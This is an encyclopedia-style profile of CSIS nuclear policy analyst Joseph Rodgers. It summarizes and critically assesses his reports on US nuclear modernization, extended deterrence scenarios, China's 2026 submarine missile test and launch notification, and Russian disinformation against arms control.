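# Joseph Rodgers: career and published work at the CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues

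## Education, career and role at CSIS

Joseph Rodgers is a nuclear policy analyst in Washington and deputy director of the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). PONI trains early-career nuclear specialists and publishes research on nuclear policy. CSIS is a private, bipartisan, non-profit research institute founded in 1962. It takes no policy positions, so the views in its publications are those of their authors.

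According to his CSIS biography, Rodgers works on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, US nuclear modernization and open-source intelligence (OSINT). The non-proliferation regime consists of the treaties, inspections and export rules meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. OSINT is analysis based on publicly or commercially available material, such as satellite images and social media posts. Journalists have recently consulted him about Iran, and the eight latest press items on his staff page, from July to September 2026, all deal with the country's nuclear sites or enriched uranium.

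### Education and early posts

Rodgers has a BA in politics from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and an MA in nonproliferation and terrorism from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. He worked as a graduate research assistant at the institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The center, which William Potter founded in 1989, researches the spread of weapons of mass destruction and trains people to work against it, according to the encyclopedia article *James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies*. Rodgers may well have held the post during his master's degree, as another student profiled by the Middlebury Institute (2016) did with the same kind of assistantship, but CSIS does not date it.

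He also interned with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institution within the UN that researches disarmament and international security.

Rodgers is now a PhD student in biodefense at George Mason University in Virginia. The programme covers the overlap of health, science and security, and prepares students to work between scientists and policymakers. Rodgers has at least one publication in the field, King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023). He was part of its seven-person team, and the team list describes him as a doctoral student in the George Mason programme. George Mason University's *Becca Earnhardt* page, a profile of a fellow student, also cites him as a co-author.

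The BioLabs team counted 69 biosafety level 4 laboratories in 27 countries, including labs under construction or planned, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Level 4 labs are for work on lethal, contagious pathogens that have few or no treatments, such as Ebola. About three quarters of the labs with a known location are in cities. Only one of the 27 countries had comprehensive national legislation on dual-use research, research that could be used for weapons as well as medicine.

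The subject is biological, but some of the methods are similar to those used in open-source work on nuclear sites. The team started from earlier studies, searched institutional websites and the wider internet, and then contacted the laboratories to check the information it had gathered. Its website had over 30,000 visits in March 2022, which the team attributed to Russia's unfounded claims about bioweapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Rodgers wrote about Russian disinformation again in January 2024, this time in connection with arms control.

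### The Project on Nuclear Issues

PONI dates from 2003. Its research covers deterrence and escalation, risk reduction and arms control, and disarmament, as CSIS's *Project on Nuclear Issues* page sets out, and it has made a set of three half-hour videos on deterrence theory for people starting out. Much of its work, though, consists of bringing younger specialists together with the people who run US nuclear policy. CSIS's *About the Project on Nuclear Issues* describes the main activities:

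- The Nuclear Scholars Initiative takes a small group of young professionals through day-long workshops with senior officials and technical experts. Each scholar has to produce a piece of research or a blog post, which PONI publishes. The 2026 class includes a Harvard master's student who works on deterrence and alliances, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2026*.
- The conference series lets early-career researchers present their work and get comments on it.
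- "Deep dives" are workshops in which 20 to 30 people from different backgrounds debate a contested nuclear question and develop recommendations.
- The Mid-Career Cadre is for people with five to fifteen years in the field. They go on international exchanges and mentor the younger participants.
- A separate initiative teaches the skills of arms control negotiation.

Some of these debates lead to reports, including Rodgers's earliest traceable CSIS publication. On September 15, 2020, PONI and its British counterpart at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, held a workshop on whether the United States was building "new" nuclear warheads. In December, Rodgers, PONI's then director Rebecca Hersman and research assistant Bryce Farabaugh published a brief drawing on it, *U.S. Nuclear Warhead Modernization and "New" Nuclear Weapons*. Much of the brief reports what workshop participants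 argued, so it is a better guide to the state of the debate than to Rodgers's own views.

US government agencies fund some of this work. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, funded the 2020 brief. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US warheads, supported PONI's autumn 2026 conference together with the national nuclear laboratories. This funding is relevant to assessing PONI's work on modernization, though the 2020 brief did include critics. It quotes former defense secretary William Perry's worry that a president might feel less restrained about using a low-yield submarine missile.

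Rodgers's role in running the programme is less well documented. CSIS credits him with leading research projects on arms control, deterrence and disarmament. CSIS's *PONI 2026 Fall Conference* (2026) lists him as giving the closing remarks at the November 17 event, with him and the current director, Heather Williams, as its two contacts. When Kelsey Hartigan was deputy director, CSIS described her as responsible for managing its national programme for developing nuclear experts. Rodgers's biography does not mention this responsibility, and it is unclear whether he inherited all her duties.

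### Titles and co-authors

The first firm date for Rodgers's time at CSIS is December 11, 2020, the date CSIS gives for the warhead brief, though he may have joined earlier. The brief's author note lists him as a program manager, and he had the same title in two articles with Hersman in February and June 2021. In May 2024, PONI's team page listed him as associate director and associate fellow, and Hartigan as deputy director. By May 2026, CSIS's *Experts and Staff* page listed Rodgers as deputy director and fellow.

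CSIS's pages list different current titles for him. In November 2026, his staff page and the conference page both listed him as "deputy director and senior fellow". The author note to a September 2026 article, CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, and his biography on the PONI site, CSIS's *Joseph Rodgers*, list him as "deputy director and fellow". None of these sources gives a date for a change in title. The author cards beside CSIS's articles don't resolve the discrepancy, because the card beside the 2020 brief lists him as deputy director while the note in the text lists him as program manager.

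His co-authors have changed with PONI's leadership and with his subjects. In 2020 and 2021 he wrote mainly with Hersman, on the US arsenal and the incoming Biden administration. In 2023 he worked with three PONI colleagues on a report about US nuclear guarantees to allies:

- Heather Williams, Hersman's successor as director, has a doctorate in war studies from King's College London and taught there before coming to PONI.
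- Kelsey Hartigan had advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense on North Korea and nuclear proliferation.
- Reja Younis had studied nuclear deterrence and crises in South Asia at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank.

Since late 2025, Rodgers has done more of his work with people outside PONI. Joseph Bermudez, who published with him on Iran in October 2025, also analyses satellite images of North Korea for CSIS. Douglas Comstock, who joined them for the September 2026 article, is CSIS's fellow for satellite imagery analysis and open-source intelligence. Bonny Lin, a China specialist at CSIS, wrote with Rodgers and Leon Li in July 2026 about a Chinese submarine missile test.

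CSIS lists Rodgers as the sole author of at least two pieces, the January 2024 disinformation paper and a March 2026 commentary on Iran's nuclear stockpile. He co-wrote most of the others, often with PONI's director as first author, so any given argument in them may not be his.

### Basic terms of nuclear policy

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing an adversary that it would lose more than it would gain. Extended deterrence is the US promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on it. Allies and adversaries both have to believe the promise, which is difficult because keeping it could bring nuclear retaliation on the United States. In *Nuclear Modernization under Competing Pressures*, Hersman and Rodgers (2021) write that allies want both a return to serious arms control and no change to US forces that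 might weaken the guarantee, two aims that can conflict. They conclude that Washington should not treat such changes as its decision alone.

Arms control covers agreements between rivals to limit weapons or their use, usually with a way to check compliance. The standard recent example is New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections. The Biden administration extended it for five years in early 2021, days before it was due to lapse. It has since expired, and there is now no binding nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries.

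The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the centre of the non-proliferation regime. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed, pledge in Article VI to pursue disarmament. Many non-nuclear states think that the five have not kept this pledge, and Hersman and Rodgers reported in 2021 that resentment was deep while all five were modernizing their arsenals. Some of those states negotiated a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The NPT's 2026 review conference ended without consensus.

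The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that they stay civilian, but governments can refuse its inspectors access. The IAEA has asked Iran about Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran has reportedly never answered. Open-source intelligence is most useful in cases like this, because anyone can buy a satellite image without Iran's permission. These images show roads, fences and tunnel entrances, but not what is inside the mountain.

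### Nuclear modernization

US nuclear modernization replaces or overhauls nearly the whole arsenal over about two decades, including the warheads and the "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. In 2021 the most disputed part was the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent (now called Sentinel), the replacement for the Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970. Opponents said it cost too much, that submarines already gave the United States a force able to survive an attack, and that missiles on permanent alert made a mistaken launch more likely. Supporters answered that, with the missiles in place, no enemy could try to disarm the United States without a very large attack on its territory. Bombers no longer stand on continuous alert, so without the missiles only submarines could respond promptly.

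Some opponents wanted to keep the Minuteman III in service for longer. Hersman and Rodgers thought that many of these proposals overlooked the need to rebuild the launch centres whichever missile sits in the silo, because the centres have to connect to a new nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. NC3 systems warn of attack and carry a leader's orders to nuclear forces. The existing American system is a Cold War network of sensors, relays, ground centres and satellites, with more than 200 separate platforms. In *Reading the Nuclear Tea Leaves*, published by CSIS in June 2021, Hersman and Rodgers explain why NC3 attracts less dispute than missiles do. People who care most about deterrence want weapons that always work when the president orders it, people who care most about safety want weapons that never go off otherwise, and both depend on NC3.

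The warhead debate in the 2020 brief is partly about what "new" and "capable" mean. The Obama administration had promised no new warheads, military missions or capabilities. The Trump administration dropped that policy and proposed the W93, the first new warhead number since the W88 of the late 1980s. The W93 would draw on an existing design, so whether it is new depends on the definition. Similarly, a more accurate bomb with a smaller explosion could count as either more or less capable than the one it replaces.

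Production was the more concrete worry, because some of the planned warheads need new plutonium pits, the cores that start the nuclear explosion, and the United States had not run a full-scale pit factory since 1989. The plan was to make 80 pits a year at two sites by 2030. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, found no precedent in the agency's past programmes for starting even initial operations by then. Hersman and Rodgers's first recommendation to the Biden administration was to make sure that timelines were feasible and costs realistic, with contingency plans for delays.

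The research focus that CSIS lists for Rodgers does not include emerging technology or artificial intelligence, though he and Hersman have mentioned both briefly. In February 2021 they listed autonomous weapons among strategic challenges, along with hypersonic missiles, space and cyber threats. That June they named AI, cyber and space as growing strategic risks. Williams wrote a *Washington Quarterly* article about AI and nuclear stability with Jessica Cox, but Rodgers was not a co-author.

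## Reports on deterrence and arms control

Most of Rodgers's work on deterrence and arms control is about either whether allies still believe the US nuclear guarantee or how rivals can limit nuclear danger without a treaty.

### Shorter publications, 2020 to 2023

Hersman and Rodgers's 2020 warhead brief discusses a debate over what counts as a "new" warhead. One objection to this debate is that the definition matters mostly in Washington, because Russia and China have to plan for what a warhead can do, whatever it is called.

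In *Reading the Nuclear Tea Leaves*, their June 2021 commentary on Biden's nuclear policy, Hersman and Rodgers described a policy community that feared either dramatic change or too little of it. They wrote it five months into the administration, when they had only early signs of its policy.

*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, which CSIS credits to Williams, Jess Link and Rodgers, followed in February 2023. It collects short papers that PONI commissioned on how a state could give up nuclear weapons in a way that would be hard to undo. The basic difficulty is that a state can dismantle its warheads and still know how to build them.

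### Alternative Nuclear Futures

*Alternative Nuclear Futures*, published in May 2023 by Williams, Hartigan, Rodgers and Younis, examines what might happen to US extended deterrence over the following ten years. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also funded this study.

In an alternative-futures study, researchers choose the two factors they think will matter most, suppose that each could turn out high or low, and write a story for each of the four combinations. They then ask what each story would mean for policy, without trying to predict which one will happen.

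PONI did this over three workshops. At the first, senior experts identified 11 trends and voted on which would matter most. The top three were the growth and diversification of nuclear arsenals, "synchronization" problems among allies, and confused messages from too many channels at once. Synchronization problems include allies competing for American attention, equipment that does not work together, and a lack of shared interests. The team built its scenarios on the arsenal and synchronization trends. Participants in the later workshops discussed what each scenario would mean for US forces, escalation and arms control.

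All four stories are set in 2032. Putin and Xi are still in power, NATO and the Asian alliances still exist, no new state has nuclear weapons, and nothing has replaced New START. The stories focus on Russia and China and mostly leave out North Korea, the Middle East and South Asia.

| Scenario | Russian and Chinese nuclear capabilities | Alliance cohesion | Prospects for arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
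| Opportunistic competition | High | Low | Treaties highly unlikely, some informal steps possible |
| Bloc competition | High | High | Limited, though allies may ask for talks |
| Shifting competition | Low | Low | Possible, but with opposition inside the United States |
| Competition and cooperation | Low | High | Better, though a formal treaty is still difficult |

The report treats opportunistic competition as the worst case and, on the trends of the time, the most likely. In this scenario, China has about 1,000 nuclear weapons, and Russia has come out of the war in Ukraine convinced that nuclear threats work. The two have no formal alliance, but each takes advantage when the United States is distracted. European allies think Washington cares mainly about Asia, while Asian allies think it is focused on Russia. Crises could break out in both regions at once. One workshop participant called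 this the "danger zone" for proliferation, because allies who doubt the U.S. security guarantee might want the means to build a bomb quickly, even if they never built one.

In bloc competition the threat is just as large, but the allies respond together. They share intelligence, hold joint exercises and keep up their defence spending. The United States might still station more nuclear weapons abroad, and Russia and China would still use nuclear threats to try to divide the allies.

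In the "shifting competition" scenario, China has only about 450 warheads, and Russia is spending on conventional forces at the expense of nuclear ones. Both put more effort into disinformation and other pressure short of war. The nuclear danger is less visible, so NATO members argue about whether US nuclear weapons should stay in Europe, and some allies are tempted to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The paper predicts a new version of the "stability-instability paradox", in which states that feel safe from nuclear war become more willing to risk smaller conflicts.

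"Competition and cooperation" is the most stable of the four. Economic trouble holds back Russia and China and pushes them closer together, but US allies agree about the threat. Both countries may also be more willing to negotiate. Even then, many allies could see cuts in US forces as a sign of weakening commitment.

#### The credibility finding

The main finding of *Alternative Nuclear Futures* is that the United States has a credibility problem in "nearly all" of the futures considered. CSIS overstates this as "all scenarios" in its summary on the PONI site.

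The finding results partly from the method. Low alliance cohesion is one of the two inputs, so the opportunistic and shifting competition scenarios include doubts about the United States from the start. The more informative result is that allies still need American assurance in the two scenarios where they are united.

Doubts about the guarantee may also do less damage than Williams and colleagues feared. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the guarantee restrains allies' nuclear ambitions despite its credibility problems, provided that Washington states it clearly and has the forces to support it. Germany, for example, ordered F-35 aircraft in 2022 to keep its role in NATO nuclear sharing. But Rühle also mentions debates in Japan and South Korea about national nuclear programmes, the kind of reaction that Williams and colleagues worried about.

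#### Technology among the drivers

Several of the study's 11 trends involve technology, including longer-range and more accurate non-nuclear weapons, competition in space and cyberspace, and the spread of disinformation through social media and open-source data. The team did not use any of these as a separate axis. Technology enters the scenarios mainly through the arsenals driver, which covers new delivery systems such as hypersonic glide vehicles (fast weapons that can manoeuvre in flight).

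The report mentions artificial intelligence only in its opportunistic competition scenario, where China uses it along with quantum computing and small satellites to modernize its forces. It doesn't examine how AI would affect deterrence. It predicts that Russia and China will invest more in non-nuclear technology even if their nuclear growth slows, and argues that the United States should keep up in both.

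#### What the scenarios can and cannot show

New America's *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* argues that disputes about nuclear weapons often come down to different expectations of how a crisis would unfold, and that analysts rarely test those expectations against alternative futures. Analysts can use scenarios to find out whether a policy depends on one particular view of the future.

The four stories don't come with probabilities, though. The authors judged what was "most likely", and a different vote at the first workshop could have produced four different stories. The fixed assumptions also limit the stories' scope. The authors assume no new nuclear states by 2032, for instance, so no story shows what would happen after an ally built its own bomb, although they say that allies' pursuit of nuclear weapons would be disastrous for the NPT. They list "wild cards" such as a Chinese invasion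 of Taiwan or a change in Iran's nuclear status, but don't analyse them in depth.

So far, events look most like the opportunistic competition scenario. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as the authors had assumed. In March, France announced plans for a larger arsenal to help protect other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Rodgers later put China's arsenal at over 600 nuclear weapons, well above the 450 in the shifting competition scenario.

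The second Trump administration still promises allies nuclear protection, but it has also damaged US credibility by verbally attacking them and threatening to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). In the 2023 stories, Washington is at worst divided over the value of its alliances and never threatens an ally's territory.

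#### Recommendations

Williams and colleagues made recommendations in three areas:

- The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration should make the nuclear weapons complex quicker to adapt. This would mean reforming procurement and working with Congress and private companies.
- Washington should commit itself publicly to its alliances and consult allies before it sets policy. Many allied participants said that what the United States calls consultation is often a one-sided conversation. The authors also wanted more joint wargames and a larger role for allies in planning.
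- The United States should look for informal ways to reduce risk with Russia and China, because formal treaties are unlikely soon. One model is the "Incidents at Sea" type of agreement, which sets rules of conduct without limiting numbers of weapons. The authors still wanted transparency and some means of verification.

These recommendations can conflict, as the authors partly acknowledge. Allies may see requests to contribute more as American withdrawal, and talks with Moscow or Beijing as appeasement. Russia and China have also long wanted to negotiate about missile defence and space weapons, and concessions on either would make some allies uneasy.

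### China's missile test and launch notification

Advance notice of missile launches is one of these informal measures. Rodgers argued for it in July 2026, after China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific.

On July 6, China fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) into international open waters for the first time. The missile carried a dummy warhead about 7,300 kilometres from the South China Sea and probably passed over parts of the Philippines, according to Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*. Liang (2026) reported in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* that it came down between Kiribati and Tuvalu.

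The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 10, 2026* assessed that China was probably testing and demonstrating its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

Rodgers and colleagues could not tell whether the missile was a JL-2 or the newer JL-3. The two have the same shape and number of stages and differ visibly only in size, which can't be judged from the Chinese photographs because they show only open water around the missile. The distance it flew doesn't identify the missile either, since it was close to the JL-2's full range and within the JL-3's, which is more than 10,000 kilometres.

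China called the launch a "routine arrangement" not directed at any country, according to Marine Link's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026). Rodgers, Lin and Li disagreed, mainly because of the timing. Australia signed a defence treaty with Fiji the same day, a large US-led naval exercise was under way, and China was starting its own exercise with Russia. They accepted that China also wanted technical data.

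The timing is only circumstantial evidence, because military exercises are common in the region. China had also apparently prepared a second option, a launch from the Bohai Sea, close to the exercise with Russia, but chose the more distant South China Sea, which fits poorly with the Russian connection.

#### How notice reduces the risk

China gave the United States and Japan only hours of notice before the test, and Australia about 23 hours. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2026) that the message to Washington also lacked details of the test. Before its 2024 test of a land-based missile, China had given five countries less than a day's notice, and all five criticized how it handled the notification.

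A missile test can be mistaken for an attack. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars follow the missile, but neither can show whether the warhead is real. Officers may have only minutes to judge what they are seeing. If they have advance notice of the launch area, direction, timing and type of missile, they can compare the track with those details. A launch that matches is probably the test, while any other launch deserves attention. Earlier notice gives diplomats more time to pass the information to the officers monitoring launches.

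Rodgers and colleagues thought this was particularly relevant to the July test because the test resembled a real attack. The missile came from waters that China protects for its missile submarines and flew thousands of kilometres along a realistic path.

Their warning of an "unintended global crisis" is harder to support. They cite no case in which anyone mistook either recent Chinese test for an attack, and a single missile heading for the South Pacific does not look much like an attempt to destroy the US arsenal. The risk would be greater during a crisis, or with several launches at once. Advance notice also helps only if the other side believes it, because a government could in principle announce a test to disguise an attack.

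#### Existing agreements

Rodgers, Lin and Li want China to follow the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. They write that its 140 members give one another at least 24 hours' notice of launches, including the launch area, direction and general class of missile. They describe China as the only major spacefaring country with ballistic missiles that remains entirely outside the code.

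The code is a political commitment, and China has never joined it. *Unpacking China's Recent SLBM Test into the Pacific* (2026), the CSIS notice for an event with Rodgers, Lin and Charles Edel, describes China as having broken the code. It would be more accurate to say that China did not meet a standard most other countries have accepted.

Some rivals have also made bilateral agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and India and Pakistan made an agreement on missile tests in 2005. China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009, but as of its 2024 test it had rejected every American proposal for one, according to NDTV's *China Launches Missile Deep Into Pacific Ocean, First Such Test Since 1980*.

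#### Why China might refuse

The agreement with Russia suggests that China accepts launch notification in principle. It may be unwilling to give the United States regular information about its forces while its arsenal is still smaller than the American one. Rodgers, Lin and Li see secrecy as a deliberate part of China's nuclear strategy. They note that China has roughly tripled its arsenal in six years without announcing how large it will become.

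China also gets some diplomatic benefit from the present arrangement. At the 2026 NPT review conference, its diplomats cited their notice of the 2024 test as evidence of transparency. China still decides each time whom to notify and when.

The commentary's claim that proper notice would have "no downsides" for China is therefore too strong, because Beijing may well see the loss of discretion as a disadvantage. Deliberate strategy may not explain the whole problem either. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the US-China nuclear relationship, more than deliberate design does. If so, Beijing might read pressure to join the code as an attempt to constrain it, even if Washington mainly wants to avoid accidents.

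The US government has much the same goal as the commentary. After the test, a US official called for a regular arrangement covering intercontinental missiles and space launches, according to WNYC's *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific*. On November 19, 2026, the Chinese, Russian and US presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention launch notification.

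### Risks of Racing

*Risks of Racing*, which CSIS published in August 2026, is about how Beijing and Moscow interpret American actions. The publication list on Rodgers's CSIS staff page credits it to "CSIS Scholars", while the report's own page lists Williams, Rodgers and Nicholas Adamopoulos, a former associate director of PONI. It is unclear from either page which parts Rodgers wrote.

The PONI team used historical sources and expert workshops to assess how Russia and China would view four possible US and British nuclear buildups. It concluded that neither country is likely to abandon its nuclear programme, because of domestic factors and long-standing distrust of the United States. But both may see some Western weapons as more escalatory than others, so the team recommended tailoring deterrence and risk reduction to Russian and Chinese fears. The British foreign ministry funded the study.

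Someone could take the main finding as an argument for building more weapons, on the grounds that American restraint would not stop Russia or China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence* argues instead that more US warheads or delivery systems would probably set off an expensive and futile arms race and make conflict more likely. Both claims could be true, because Russia and China might continue their programmes even if the United States showed restraint, and speed them up if it built more weapons.

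## Disinformation, open-source intelligence and AI

In *Information Pollution and What It Means for Arms Control*, which CSIS published in January 2024, Rodgers argues that Russia uses disinformation, or deliberate falsehoods, to wear down trust in arms control. He says this matters because treaties depend on political support.

Inkstick's *Arms Control in Today's Disinformation Environment Part I* had already made the connection, explaining that inspection bodies can only work if states accept their findings and that Russia's actions over Syria had damaged this trust. Rodgers adds three detailed cases and a set of recommendations. He thanks Suzanne Claeys, a former PONI colleague, for contributing to the ideas and recommendations in earlier versions. The paper had no direct sponsor, which is relevant because he criticizes the response of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the funder of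 two of his earlier PONI publications.

### The three cases

#### The Douma chemical attack

On April 7, 2018, gas cylinders fell on two residential buildings in Douma, Syria. Rodgers attributes both attacks to the Syrian military and puts the death toll at 40 to 70. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, later found evidence of chlorine.

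Official Russian and Syrian Twitter accounts and state media quickly denied the attack, offering contradictory theories. Trolls, bots and partly automated accounts in Syria, Russia and Iran joined in and attacked the OPCW and the White Helmets, a Syrian humanitarian group. After about a week the claims spread to activists and bloggers who already opposed Western intervention, and then to academics, former officers and celebrities. Rodgers names the actress Susan Sarandon, the MIT professor Theodore Postol and Tulsi Gabbard, later a presidential candidate. He writes that influencers and academics repeated the falsehoods unknowingly.

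News organizations moved on after the first week or so, while the sites spreading false accounts kept publishing them. The official response was slow, and the OPCW did not issue its final report until March 2019. That October, WikiLeaks released documents from two people who disputed the findings. An independent investigation concluded that the two had misrepresented their connection to the inquiry and deliberately breached confidentiality, but claims of a cover-up still reached the mainstream media.

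Open-source investigators were faster. Bellingcat, a group that specializes in this work, used photos and videos from social media to establish a timeline and roughly locate the attacks. It tentatively concluded that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine. The New York Times published its own visual reconstruction in June 2018.

Rodgers's main evidence of the campaign's effect is an Atlantic Council finding about Twitter. Between April 10 and 16, six of the ten most-retweeted posts on Douma came from supporters of Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. Rodgers takes this as a sign that disinformation dominated the conversation. But he also writes that the campaign had little impact at first because mainstream coverage was so heavy. The Twitter figure is from that early period and covers only the top ten of 487,000 posts. Also, a post from an Assad supporter isn't necessarily false.

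The campaign did not stop governments from acting either. The United States, Britain and France struck Syrian targets on April 14. In June, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for attacks.

#### The Ukrainian laboratories

From October 2021 to December 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency does fund research at several laboratories there, but Rodgers explains that the research is for medical countermeasures, safety and disease surveillance.

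Much of this campaign went through official channels. Russia and China expressed "serious concerns" about American biological activities in a joint statement at the UN in October 2021, and Putin and Xi did so again three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 Igor Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops, said the United States probably wanted agents that would infect particular ethnic groups. Russia held an informal UN Security Council session on the subject in April. In June it called for a formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the consultation ended in September without formal conclusions. China repeated the allegations but hesitated to say they justified the invasion.

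In the United States, Tucker Carlson, Steve Bannon and Alex Jones spread the story, and the hashtag #biolabs trended on Twitter. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency responded with fact sheets and YouTube videos, which spread less widely than the false claims and which many Americans did not believe. The agency was also defending itself, with no influential outsider to confirm its account.

Rodgers shows that the story reached a lot of people, but not how many believed it. A hashtag can trend partly because people are arguing against it. To support his larger claim that the campaign undermined trust in the Biological Weapons Convention, he would need evidence about the treaty's members, such as a change in how they voted or what they were willing to report. The consultation doesn't show much damage, since Russia did not get a formal finding against the United States.

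#### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising concerns with Russia about its 9M729 cruise missile in 2013 and formally declared a violation in July 2014.

Russian officials at first denied that the missile existed. Once the United States released information about it, they said it complied with the treaty. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its Aegis missile defence system in Romania. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov and other officials made the claims in meetings and public statements, and state media such as the news agency TASS reported them. Russia did not use the high-tech methods of the other two campaigns.

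American secrecy made this easier. The evidence came from "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors that governments use to monitor treaties from a distance, and publishing it could have revealed how those systems worked. Washington gave no concrete public explanation of the violation until November 2018, when Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, briefed the press. Until then, Russia offered more details than the United States did. The technical argument over what counts as a "ground-launched" missile was also hard for the public to follow.

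This case has the weakest evidence of an effect among the three. Rodgers says disinformation influenced the treaty's collapse, but by his own account, the United States withdrew in August 2019 because Russia had a banned missile and would not give it up. Russia had not persuaded NATO's foreign ministers, who had already declared it in material breach. Disinformation may have given Russia some extra time, but that is a much smaller claim than the one Rodgers makes.

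### Does offence have the advantage?

Rodgers draws four findings from the cases:

- Offence has the advantage in disinformation. Russia can try dozens of stories and then push whichever one catches on, a method that two RAND researchers call the "firehose of falsehood". The United States has to stick to the facts.
- Russian disinformation was most successful when Americans picked it up and passed it on.
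- Open-source investigations are vital to the defence, especially when few Americans trust their government.
- Disinformation makes it harder to prove that a state has kept or broken an agreement, and it undermines the transparency that arms control depends on.

Rodgers's evidence does not fully support two of these claims. He says that American audiences mattered in all three cases, but he names no American who spread Russia's account of the INF Treaty. He also says that open-source analysts played a crucial role in all three, but he describes their work only in the Douma case.

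The first finding is convincing about the time each side needs, since someone can make up a story about a chemical attack very quickly, while the OPCW needed almost a year to investigate one. But a campaign that is quick to produce can still fail, so to show that offence usually wins, Rodgers would have to compare successful campaigns with unsuccessful ones. He looks only at three that he considers effective. He acknowledges that causality is difficult to assess and that a story can go viral without changing any policy.

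However, Rodgers thinks it worked well when the Biden administration declassified evidence of Moscow's plans before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Perhaps the advantage goes to whichever side first publishes something specific and believable. In the INF dispute, that was often Russia, partly because Washington kept its evidence secret. If so, the United States could reduce its disadvantage by publishing earlier.

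### Recommendations

Rodgers makes four recommendations to the US government:

- "Defend forward" by disrupting disinformation early, instead of improvising a response each time, and by protecting critical infrastructure.
- Declassify intelligence more flexibly when this would not harm national security.
- Include measures against disinformation in future arms control agreements, whether formal or informal. Members would have to take their concerns to a consultative commission or another agreed channel, and making claims elsewhere could count as a violation.
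- Give open-source intelligence (OSINT) a role in arms control, with more government sponsorship and public training.

The second is the best supported, because the INF case shows the harm secrecy caused. But Rodgers is inconsistent about the US fact sheets on the Ukrainian laboratories, which he first describes as ineffective and later cites as a help to fact-based arguments. They may have been useful to officials and journalists without persuading the wider public, but he doesn't make that distinction.

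"Defend forward" is much vaguer. Rodgers doesn't specify what the government should do to disrupt a false story, which is a serious gap if such stories are most effective when Americans repeat them. Action against an American television host would raise far more free-speech problems than action against a Russian bot network.

The treaty proposal also has practical problems. Russia promoted its laboratory claims partly through the Biological Weapons Convention's consultation process, so an official channel would not necessarily keep false claims out. The INF Treaty had a special verification commission, which took up the missile dispute in 2016 and soon stalled. A rule against outside accusations might have restricted the United States, which spent years publicly accusing Russia of a real violation.

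Government money could help open-source groups do more, but it might make them somewhat less credible. Rodgers argues that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency needed independent voices to support its account. Russia would find it easier to dismiss an analyst on a government grant.

### The 2023 essay on open-source intelligence

Rodgers had discussed the weaknesses of OSINT six months earlier. In July 2023, PONI published *Reactions from the Next Generation*, a set of responses by Williams, Kwong and colleagues to the book *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. Rodgers responded to the chapter on the growing number of nuclear analysts outside government, written by Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of US intelligence.

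In her introduction, Williams cites his essay on the increasing vulnerability of OSINT to "poisoning", but the essay is mostly about honest mistakes. Rodgers warns that analysts can unintentionally fill public debate with "disinformation" that seems well supported, although the usual word for an unintended falsehood is misinformation. One of his examples, from Zegart, is a 2001 claim that Saddam Hussein had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 1989.

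Intelligence officers have to spend time checking errors like this. But Rodgers also thinks that open-source analysts can correct one another. In 2011 Phillip Karber and a group of Georgetown students claimed that China had tunnels holding up to 3,000 hidden nuclear weapons, and other analysts re-examined the images and found serious errors. According to a review of the book from NDU Press (2024), the claim still caused consternation in the Pentagon and Congress.

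Rodgers also sees flaws in government intelligence, repeating Zegart's point that US agencies have a poor record of assessing foreign nuclear programmes and have tended to overestimate them. Open-source work is also quicker to publish and can expose government lies. His example is his former employer, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which has repeatedly challenged North Korean claims about missiles and nuclear tests.

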